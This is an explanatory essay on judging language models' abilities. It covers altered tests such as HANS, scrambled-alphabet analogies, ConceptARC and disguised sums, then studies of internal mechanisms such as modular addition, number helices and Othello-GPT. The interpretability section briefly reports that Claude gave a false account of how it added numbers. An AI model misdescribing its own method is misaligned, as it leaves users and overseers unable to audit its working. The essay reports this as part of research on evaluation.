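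### The argument from fragile performance

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a common argument that uses failures on altered tests to cast doubt on a model's abilities. They introduce it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only at chance level on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the argument goes like this:

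1. If a model has a capability, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains its successes.

The argument justifies only lowering our confidence. Critics who conclude directly from a failed test that the model cannot reason are claiming much more than the argument supports.

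Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can work, but they think people apply it too quickly. A failure may have a better explanation than a missing capability. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry", for example. They don't receive the word as letters but as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like bad eyesight than an inability to count. In terms of the argument, the second step fails, because being able to count isn't enough for this task. (Someone who needs letters counted still shouldn't use such a model.)

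Another difficulty is deciding how new a question has to be. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so evaluators write fresh questions that no model can have seen. But if they only change the characters' names in a familiar story about false beliefs, a model that has memorised the original may still get the answer right. Nobody has a principled threshold for how much novelty is enough, and people also do better on problems like those they have met before. This difficulty makes passes harder to interpret than failures, because a model that fails when only the names have changed has failed a very easy test of generality.

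Grzankowski and colleagues point out that theories disagree about what belief requires. That point applies here too, but it matters much less for skills such as addition, where everyone agrees on the right answers.

### A test that defeats word matching

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a well-known altered test of language models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. The second method gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply "The actor paid the judge."

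McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect this shortcut because they found 2,158 examples in the standard training set that fitted the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They also suspected two narrower rules. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced." The other is that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept."

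They then generated 30,000 items, of which the rules get half right and half wrong. To keep the comparison fair, they used only plausible sentences, so that common sense wouldn't give away the answer, and verbs that appeared often in the relevant constructions in the models' training data.

One of the four models they tested was BERT, then among the best language models available. It scored 84% on the standard test. On the new items, it got 95% to 99% right when the rules gave the correct answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, it got 16% right for word matching, 4% for unbroken runs and 16% for clauses. Guessing would have scored 50%, so BERT did far worse than chance, as we would expect if it followed the rules. If the new sentences had simply been too hard for it, its scores should have been closer to 50%.

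The new items were harder for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on standard items in an earlier study, although linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about as well on the misleading items (77%) as on the others (75%), so the shortcuts can't explain their mistakes. The crowdworkers' scores slightly overstate how well people do, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of the 200 crowdworkers for failing simple control questions.

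BERT's failure came largely from its training examples. When the researchers added 30,000 examples built like the test items, it scored 100% on every part of the test. BERT might have learned only those sentence patterns, so they also left some patterns out of the extra training. It then got every item right when the subject and object were swapped ("The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't imply "The artist mentioned the senators"). It got no passive sentences right, so it had learned something more general than a list of patterns, but not the whole skill.

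Models that score about the same on a standard test can differ greatly on an altered one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but between 0% and 66.2% on examples that swapped subject and object.

Later models improved unevenly. According to *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), GPT-4 got more than 90% of the misleading word-matching items right, but fewer than half of the misleading items for the two narrower rules. Smaller models trained specifically for inference can still fail badly. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), such models answered that the first sentence implied the second on 94.7% of items, but it did in only half.

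An evaluator can also do the reverse and remove information that the intended skill needs. A system that still succeeds may not be using that skill. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the nouns from inference items. Systems that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on a standard test, but only 14% to 29% on a harder one whose items people had written to fool models. To check whether the systems had memorised test items, the researchers wrote 368 new ones. All eight language models kept more of their performance on new items written in the style of the standard test than on new items without its telltale cues. Memorisation can't explain this difference because all the items were new, so the models were probably using cues in the way people write such items. It is still unclear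 whether models that reason in writing before they answer do the same.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

McCoy and colleagues designed their test items around specific shortcuts that models might use. In a later dispute about analogies, critics had only a general suspicion that models did well on problems similar to their training text, so the models' failures were harder to interpret.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which reported that GPT-3 could solve a wide range of analogy problems without being shown worked examples. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* becomes *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues also invented a puzzle using grids of digits, on which GPT-3 did better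 than their human participants.

Critics replied that letter puzzles of this kind, and certainly the alphabet, are common in the text that models learn from. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in their *Response* (2023), and later Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, gave models puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet. Hodel and West's began *x y l k w b f z t n j*, so if *xylk* becomes *xylw*, then *bfzt* becomes *bfzn*. The rule is the same as before, and the question includes the new alphabet, but the models did much worse. Millière and Rathkopf report that Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

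Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve the new puzzles, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Counting would then be an auxiliary factor, and the failures would be little evidence of whether models can reason by analogy.

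They tested this by giving GPT-4 the puzzles with and without the ability to write and run code. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. With code, there was no significant difference between GPT-4 and people. Of the people, 99 had tried puzzles with one-place moves and 97 had tried puzzles with two-place moves. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code for counting, but it wrote programs to find the letters' positions and then worked out the analogy itself. Of its wrong answers, 46% fitted some other valid rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

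This is good evidence against the view that GPT-4 could only repeat familiar puzzles. A program that returns the position of *t* in a list doesn't reveal which rule connects two strings of letters, so GPT-4 must have got the rule from somewhere else.

This result is weaker evidence that counting caused the earlier failures, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which alone can improve a model's answers a lot. They also scored only 120 answers from the version with code, compared with 600 from the other. To isolate counting, they could have let GPT-4 write out its reasoning without running code, or printed each letter's position in the question.

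It is also debatable how much counting the easier puzzles need. To find the letter after *t*, a person can look for *t* in the printed alphabet and read the next letter. Millière and Rathkopf reply that people still have to keep track of how many steps to take, which is trivial for someone looking at the list but may be hard for a model. One could check this by asking the model which letter follows *t*, without any analogy. If it usually answers correctly but still fails the puzzle, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failure.

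On this evidence, the GPT-4 of early 2024 could solve these puzzles about as well as people when it could use code and had room to reason, but not when it had neither. Anyone deciding whether to use it would need to know both facts. Whether GPT-4 "has" analogical reasoning depends on whether the coding tool counts as part of the system.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also find out how a model solves a puzzle by asking it for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using a set of 480 visual puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as the removal of the top and bottom objects. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are modelled on those in ARC,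 a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but are simpler.

Models have improved quickly at these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported 25% accuracy for GPT-4 and 91% for people. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 77%, compared with 73% for people when Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts.

In that comparison, people saw pictures, while o3 got its 77% on grids written as numbers, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 pictures instead, it scored 6%, or 29% when it could use programming tools to analyse them.

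Beger and colleagues then compared the rules that solvers stated with the rules the puzzles' designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but depends on arbitrarily assigned colour numbers. The researchers called such rules "correct-unintended".

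With text grids and programming tools, about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was about the same for Gemini, but 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. Models also stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, especially with pictures, where this happened often. The table compares how often each model gave the right answer with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its answer was right. The rule figures for text are calculated from the breakdown that Beger and colleagues published.

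| Model | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right answer | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

As a measure of how often a model finds the intended rule, accuracy overrates o3 and Gemini on text and underrates all three models on pictures. It also gives a misleading ranking on text, where o3 scored about 20 percentage points higher than Claude but stated the intended rule just as often.

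It might seem chauvinist to mark a rule down for being unintended, since the designers intended the rule a person would use. Beger and colleagues say that they don't consider such rules incorrect. It is fairer to check whether the unintended rules worked on the new grid, which their figures allow. On text, o3's answer was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. For Gemini the figures were 95% and 54%, and for Claude 77% and 36%. Part of this gap may arise because difficult puzzles make both odd rules and wrong answers more likely. Even so, the gap is a much better reason to distrust these rules than the fact that people wouldn't have thought of them.

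The comparison with people is less secure. For about 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody had collected rules for their wrong answers. People who saw digits instead of colours might also have used tricks with numbers. The models' answers matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a match doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer. Claude's description of carrying the one also matched its sum, even though Claude hadn't added the numbers that way.

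### Newer models

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a more recent model, GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or #, which doesn't change the underlying puzzle. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest the model had become too used to the digits, though the symbols may also be harder for it to read. It still kept about four-fifths of its score, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success.

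For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one of the ten right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently.

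A score of 23% is hard to judge. If the model had a 63% chance on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so it seems to have found a reliable method for some puzzles and not for others. But a solver who always knew the rule and slipped on one grid in seven would get all ten right only about a fifth of the time. Counting perfect sets alone therefore can't show whether a solver has the wrong rule or is applying the right one carelessly.

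Shortcuts also remain common on much harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' solutions to advanced science problems. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from what they consider invalid shortcuts, such as guessing, trying many numbers, or starting from an answer and checking that it fits.

Some of these shortcuts are worse than others. A guess doesn't help with the next problem, but a numerical search may solve a whole class of problems, and engineers often use one when they can't derive a formula. Ren and colleagues are right that an answer found by search doesn't show that a model can derive the result, but it may show that the model can find it, which is sometimes all the user wants.

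### Sums disguised as questions

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from altered tests, that language models have "no genuine reasoning capacities". The researchers gave four models simple additions in which words stood for the digits and the plus sign. Each prompt explained the code and asked for the calculation. The words were nonsense at the easiest level and formed a question with a one-word answer at the hardest. In one such question, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign, so "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071. The researchers expected this wording to make a model more likely to reply "Paris".

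GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% with nonsense words to 40% with questions, and DeepSeek's r1 fell from 96% to 40%. The sums were equally hard at every level, so the misleading words must have interfered. But DeepSeek's v3 fell only from 100% to 88%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 100% at every level except the hardest, where it scored 94%.

The general conclusion therefore doesn't follow. De Leeuw and colleagues blame the errors on the nature of language models, but o1 is a language model too, and it nearly always ignored the misleading words. If GPT-4o's failures are evidence that it can't handle arbitrary symbols, o1's successes should be evidence that o1 can. The researchers instead describe the four models together and give more weight to the failures. However, only the two reasoning models, o1 and r1, ever answered the question in place of the sum, which is a surprising weakness. At one level,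 o1 did this in 6% of trials.

Their evidence on newer models is a single trial, in which o3 answered the sum about France with 9496 instead of 40896. One wrong answer isn't enough to estimate how often o3 makes this mistake, let alone how often later models do. The experiments with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 suggest that newer models still lose accuracy when a test changes, but those models faced different changes, and neither came close to failing completely.

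### The same standard for people

People also reason less well when the words mislead them. For example, someone might argue that all mammals breathe air and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, as becomes obvious if we replace whales with birds. Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter of an argument changes how well people judge its logic. A 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models and found content effects in both. Each judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with what they would expect to be true.

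De Leeuw and colleagues found a content effect in additions. People show content effects too, so if such an effect proved that a system has no genuine reasoning, people wouldn't have any either. It is more sensible to conclude that both reason, but unreliably when familiar associations suggest a different answer. De Leeuw and colleagues didn't give their coded sums to people, so we don't know how many people would have made mistakes.

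Grzankowski and colleagues compare other mistakes in the same way. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave the same answer to a version in which the mother died instead. Some users took this as proof that AI only regurgitates, but people don't treat the Moses mistake as proof that humans can't read.

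Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less prone than models to the mistake about the surgeon. Pointing out that people also make it is a good reply to someone who treats one foolish error as decisive, but models may still make such errors more often. To apply the same standard to both, researchers have to give people and models the same items and count the errors. When McCoy and colleagues did this, BERT performed much worse than people on the misleading items.

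### What altered tests leave open

An altered test can show where a system starts to fail, but different mechanisms may fail at the same point. GPT-4 could have failed on the scrambled alphabet because it couldn't count, because it had no room to reason, or because it couldn't apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar material. Its wrong answers alone don't show which. BERT's errors were easier to explain because McCoy and colleagues had predicted their direction, but even those didn't prove that BERT was using the suspected rules.

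A pass has a similar limitation, because it is evidence against only the shortcuts that the evaluator thought of. Go programs that could beat the best human players later lost to a strange style of play that ordinary opponents hadn't tried. Passes also become less informative over time, because the items in a published altered test can end up in the training text of later models. BERT's perfect scores after extra training show how much difference that can make.

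Millière and Buckner therefore recommend combining careful behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the model. If researchers think a model matches words instead of tracking who did what to whom, they can look for internal states that represent the subject of a sentence, change them, and see whether the model's answer changes.

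## Studies of the mechanisms inside models

When a failed test has several possible explanations, researchers can sometimes choose between them by examining what the model computes. They can't rely on the model's own account, as Claude's story about carrying the one showed. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude chose the answer to a calculation first and then found steps that led to it. Models learn their own strategies in training, and Anthropic says these strategies arrive "inscrutable to us".

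### Reading internal states and changing them

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers often study these by training a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact about the text, such as whether a subject is plural, from the activations alone. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts yes if the total is above zero. If a probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information.

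A probe may find information that the model does not use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a comparison with climate models, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a suitably trained program could find jet streams in their states. Millière and Buckner therefore treat a successful probe as evidence of correlation only.

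To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They can delete some of them (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching), or strengthen them (steering). For example, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, or showed a picture of it. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

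Such a strong push shows that the pattern can control the output, but not that it does so in an ordinary conversation. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that researchers can pick out a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that contributes little to what the network normally does.

### Adding on a clock

A very small network provides a clear example of a method unlike the human one. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 112, much as hours wrap round after 12. The training data included only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

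At first the network memorised the answers, like a small version of Block's machine, and it soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. By disabling different parts of the network at different stages, the researchers found that a general method had been developing alongside the memorised answers. The rise was complete only once a penalty on large weights had removed those answers. The network's score on the training sums was perfect before and after the rise, so the only ways to tell memorisation from the general method were to test it on new sums or examine its internal workings.

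The method turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 90°. The extra 90° is three hours, so eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock.

The network has no dial to turn, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

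cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 7, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position reached on the dial. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the dial, the neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network pick the wrong one. The network avoids this by using five dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose we give the clock a second dial, on which each hour is 150°. The right answer still scores 1 on it, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. An answer five hours out scores well on the second dial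 but badly on the first. When we add the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

Researchers can't test this network on longer numbers, because it accepts only 113 numbers as inputs. Its method is as general as the task allows and involves nothing like carrying. If someone denied that it can do modular addition because people do it differently, they couldn't point to a sum it gets wrong.

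### A helix in larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for something similar in three general-purpose models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so circles alone aren't enough. The models represent a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 tracks the last digit. Together, the line and circles form a helix with nine components: *a* itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T.

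To check that the models use the helix, the researchers inserted it in place of the models' internal state for a number. If GPT-J was computing 71 + 25, for example, they would replace its state for 71 with the helix for 34 and measure how far the output moved towards 59. On average, the helix had about 86% of the effect of inserting the complete state. A helix fitted to the same numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

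In GPT-J, some early components copy the two helices to the end of the sum, the middle layers build a helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the middle layers use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step. Their evidence is weaker for Llama, which they think also uses other methods.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number in addition problems, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. The researchers attribute these errors to the final stage, where GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so when the right answer is 42, both 32 and 52 also score highly. Forgotten carries don't explain the low answers. A child who forgets to carry in 27 + 15 also gets 32, but if GPT-J were making the same mistake, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the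 last digits added up to more than 10, and they weren't.

The strange method also has an advantage over adding along a straight line, like the number line in a classroom. Such a line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to add, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Small errors of position on the line are enough to make an answer wrong, and the circles help correct them. Decimal digits help us in much the same way, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the next one every hundred.

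### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a less tidy account of how such models do arithmetic. They examined single neurons, the smallest units of a network, in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia. In Llama3-8B, one neuron becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Such neurons help the model solve 226 − 68. Other neurons respond when a number is even, leaves a certain remainder when divided, or has a particular digit in a particular place. Each slightly raises the scores of some answers. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 159 and another favours answers ending in 8, only 158 is raised by both.

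The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or a robust algorithm.

The helix and the bag of heuristics partly describe the same thing. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8, for example, behaves as if it responds to the helix's circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating features as one part of a messier mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see them as the working parts of a single algorithm. For judging whether the model can add, the range of sums the method works for matters more than how unified the method is.

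The two studies give some idea of that coverage:

| Model | Numbers up to 99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Numbers up to 300 (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 8B (version 3.1, then 3) | 98.0% | 97% |

GPT-J and Pythia get much worse at three digits, and there is some reason to attribute this to their internal workings, because GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100. But the comparison is imperfect, because Kantamneni and Tegmark put an instruction before each sum, having found that the models did significantly worse without one, while Nikankin and colleagues gave only the sum. Two closely related versions of Llama did almost equally well on both ranges, so an unfamiliar method evidently doesn't have to fail at three digits.

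Neither study tested long numbers, because both used only numbers that a model receives as a single token. The bag of heuristics gives a reason to expect errors on longer ones. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a twelve-digit sum. A model that receives such a number in chunks of three digits might apply its rules to each chunk, but it would also need a way to carry from one chunk to the next. This is a good objection from mechanism because it predicts which sums should go wrong, and anyone can test them.

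### One sum inside Claude

Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59 fits the same pattern. Beckmann and Queloz report that one path estimates the sum at about 92, a second finds that the last digit is 5, and a third finds that the last two digits are 95. The first two paths would be enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The trace covers a single sum, so it doesn't show what Claude does with longer ones. If the same method were used, with one path supplying the last two digits, the estimate of size would have to be within 50 of the true total. For 4,836 + 2,759, an estimate of 7,600 would do, because 7,595 is the nearest number ending in 95. For two twelve-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in ten billion, so a rough one would not be enough. A model that handles such sums must have some other way to find the middle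 digits, perhaps by writing out the steps. If it has none, it will get those digits wrong, and that error, rather than its unfamiliar way of finding the other digits, will be the defect.

When Claude gives a false account of how it added numbers, it fails at explaining its method, which is a separate capability from addition. Someone who needs a correct total can ignore the false account unless they also need to audit the working.

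### Do models know grammar?

The dispute over syntax is harder to settle than the one over arithmetic because some linguists deny that producing grammatical sentences is evidence of syntactic ability. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull took this position in their 2023 essay. They belong to the generative tradition, which explains a speaker's ability by an internal system of rules for building sentences. Millière and Rathkopf summarise their view as the claim that language models write grammatically without knowing any such rules.

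The argument goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1950s. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, and the same words in reverse order are neither sensible nor grammatical. Nobody had written either, so a model that only counted words would give both the same low probability. Chomsky concluded that frequency can't determine whether a sentence is grammatical.

Researchers can now test this claim on models that learned from word statistics. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the closer noun "cabinet", because "to the cabinet" is a phrase inside the subject. To see whether a model follows this structure, researchers give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models are sensitive to structure in many tests of this kind, including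 ones where the related words are far apart.

A model might still make verbs agree with their subjects by using a collection of shallow cues. Researchers can test for this by controlling the training data. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every subject was right next to its verb, and the models still made verbs agree when many words came between. A model that had learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would have failed.

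Researchers can also test what information a model uses by changing its activations. When Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at agreement, so it had been using that information. Researchers have also found circuits for agreement and for sentences such as "Which book did she say he read?", where a reader has to connect "book" with "read" across the words between them. These findings are strong evidence that a statistical learner can pick up sentence structure. But a model doesn't always use that structure when it should. BERT, for example, largely ignored it when judging whether one sentence implied another.

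The linguists' best reply is that their theory is about how children learn language. A child hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?", which fit at least two rules for forming questions. One rule moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. The first rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Generative linguists say that children don't make such errors, even though nobody corrects them and what they hear doesn't show which rule is right. The linguists infer that children are born with constraints that lead them to the right rule.

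Millière and Buckner accept that large language models don't directly challenge this argument. The models are trained on written text and code instead of speech, and on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. Small models trained on something closer to a child's experience could help test the argument, because researchers can remove a construction from the training text and see whether the model learns it anyway.

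A linguist can soundly reply that "grammatical competence" means the system that children are born to acquire, but this is a claim about children and does not deny that models can grasp grammar. Millière and Rathkopf's charge of mechanistic chauvinism is therefore fair only against those who go on to infer that a model's grasp of grammar is fake.

### A board inside the model

Critics also doubt that a system trained on text can represent what the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules.

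Othello is a demanding choice because the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. The researchers trained Othello-GPT without the games that began with a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games. It still chose legal moves in those games, so it wasn't repeating games it had seen.

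Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the best probes had an error rate of 1.7%. To find out whether the model used this information, they changed its internal record of a disc from black to white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz reasonably take this as evidence that the model relies on a representation of the board.

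Lin and colleagues later found, however, that the model uses many narrow rules in parallel. One rule updates certain squares only when someone plays on A4 while particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules then suffice.

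Changing the model's internal board still changes its moves, so these rules don't show that the board is an illusion. In Marr's terms, the board is part of what the model computes, and the rules are how it computes it. The rules' narrowness matters only if they leave some cases uncovered. Othello has 64 squares, so a finite set of rules can cover it. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Othello with arithmetic, where no set of such rules is likely to cover every result.

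In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains those paths and also gives the force on each planet, so the researchers trained the network further on forces to see whether it would use anything like that law. It predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense. They also trained Othello models to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of legal moves, as if the models had kept only what they needed to predict the next move.

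Vafa and colleagues gave the network a task that should be easy for any system that has grasped the law, whatever method it uses, so they weren't faulting it for working differently from a physicist. The result is evidence against the claim that the network had learned the law, but not against its forecasts of orbits like those it trained on. The extra training may have been too clumsy to bring out what the network had learned, but that objection needs its own evidence, such as a different method that succeeds in eliciting the law.

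### General methods alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding, each tied to a kind of internal organisation:

- Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern does for names and pictures of the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeping track of facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
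- Principled understanding means finding the rule behind many facts, as Nanda's network did when it replaced its memorised sums with rotation.

The tiers describe how a system organises what it has learned, but are a poor guide to how much it can do. Nanda's network reaches the highest tier but can only add modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that such a method is fixed once training ends. They say models are weaker at discovering a new rule on the spot, and cite the ARC puzzles. However, o3 has since matched people's accuracy on the simpler ConceptARC set.

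The most useful finding from these studies for an evaluator is that a model rarely has just one way of doing a task. It uses general circuits, memorised text and crude rules in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Researchers have called this a "motley mix". Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by identifying and removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model then became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

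Researchers have found a circuit in models that follows the form of a logical argument whatever the argument is about. Yet models are less willing to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about fruit. Both arguments are valid, but other mechanisms respond to the odd content and outweigh the circuit. An evaluator could wrongly conclude from the circuit that the model reasons well, or from the mistake alone that it has no grasp of logical form.

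Beckmann and Queloz are pessimistic about trusting models. They say that we trust people's understanding partly because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. A model's success, however broad, doesn't show whether it comes from a principle or from many shortcuts.

They are right that success alone doesn't reveal whether a model uses a principle or a shortcut, but this matters less than they suggest when the test samples the work the model will do, as when a firm tries a model on thousands of its own contracts. The difference shows when the work changes, because a shortcut may not carry over to new cases the way a principle can. Their comparison also rather flatters people. They concede that people rely on shortcuts too, and content effects in human reasoning are one sign of this.

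### Looking for familiar mechanisms

Studies of mechanism are biased towards what researchers already have a name for, because that is easiest to recognise. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that most methods begin with a human concept. A probe for deception, for example, needs examples that someone has labelled as deceptive. Such methods are good at finding the distinctions a model makes that overlap with ours, but much worse at finding its other distinctions.

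Li and colleagues first used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT and got high error rates. They succeeded only with a more complicated probe, which might have been working out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then labeled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes could read nearly every square. The model had stored the board in a simple form all along, but in terms the first researchers hadn't thought to look for.

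The bias can produce errors in both directions. Someone who looks for carrying digits and doesn't find it may conclude that a model can't add. A search for a human-like mechanism may also turn up one that the model never uses, if the tool is flexible enough. Li and colleagues ran a control with randomly scrambled versions of the moves and still saw traces of the board's layout, although much weaker ones, so the method itself may have produced part of the pattern.

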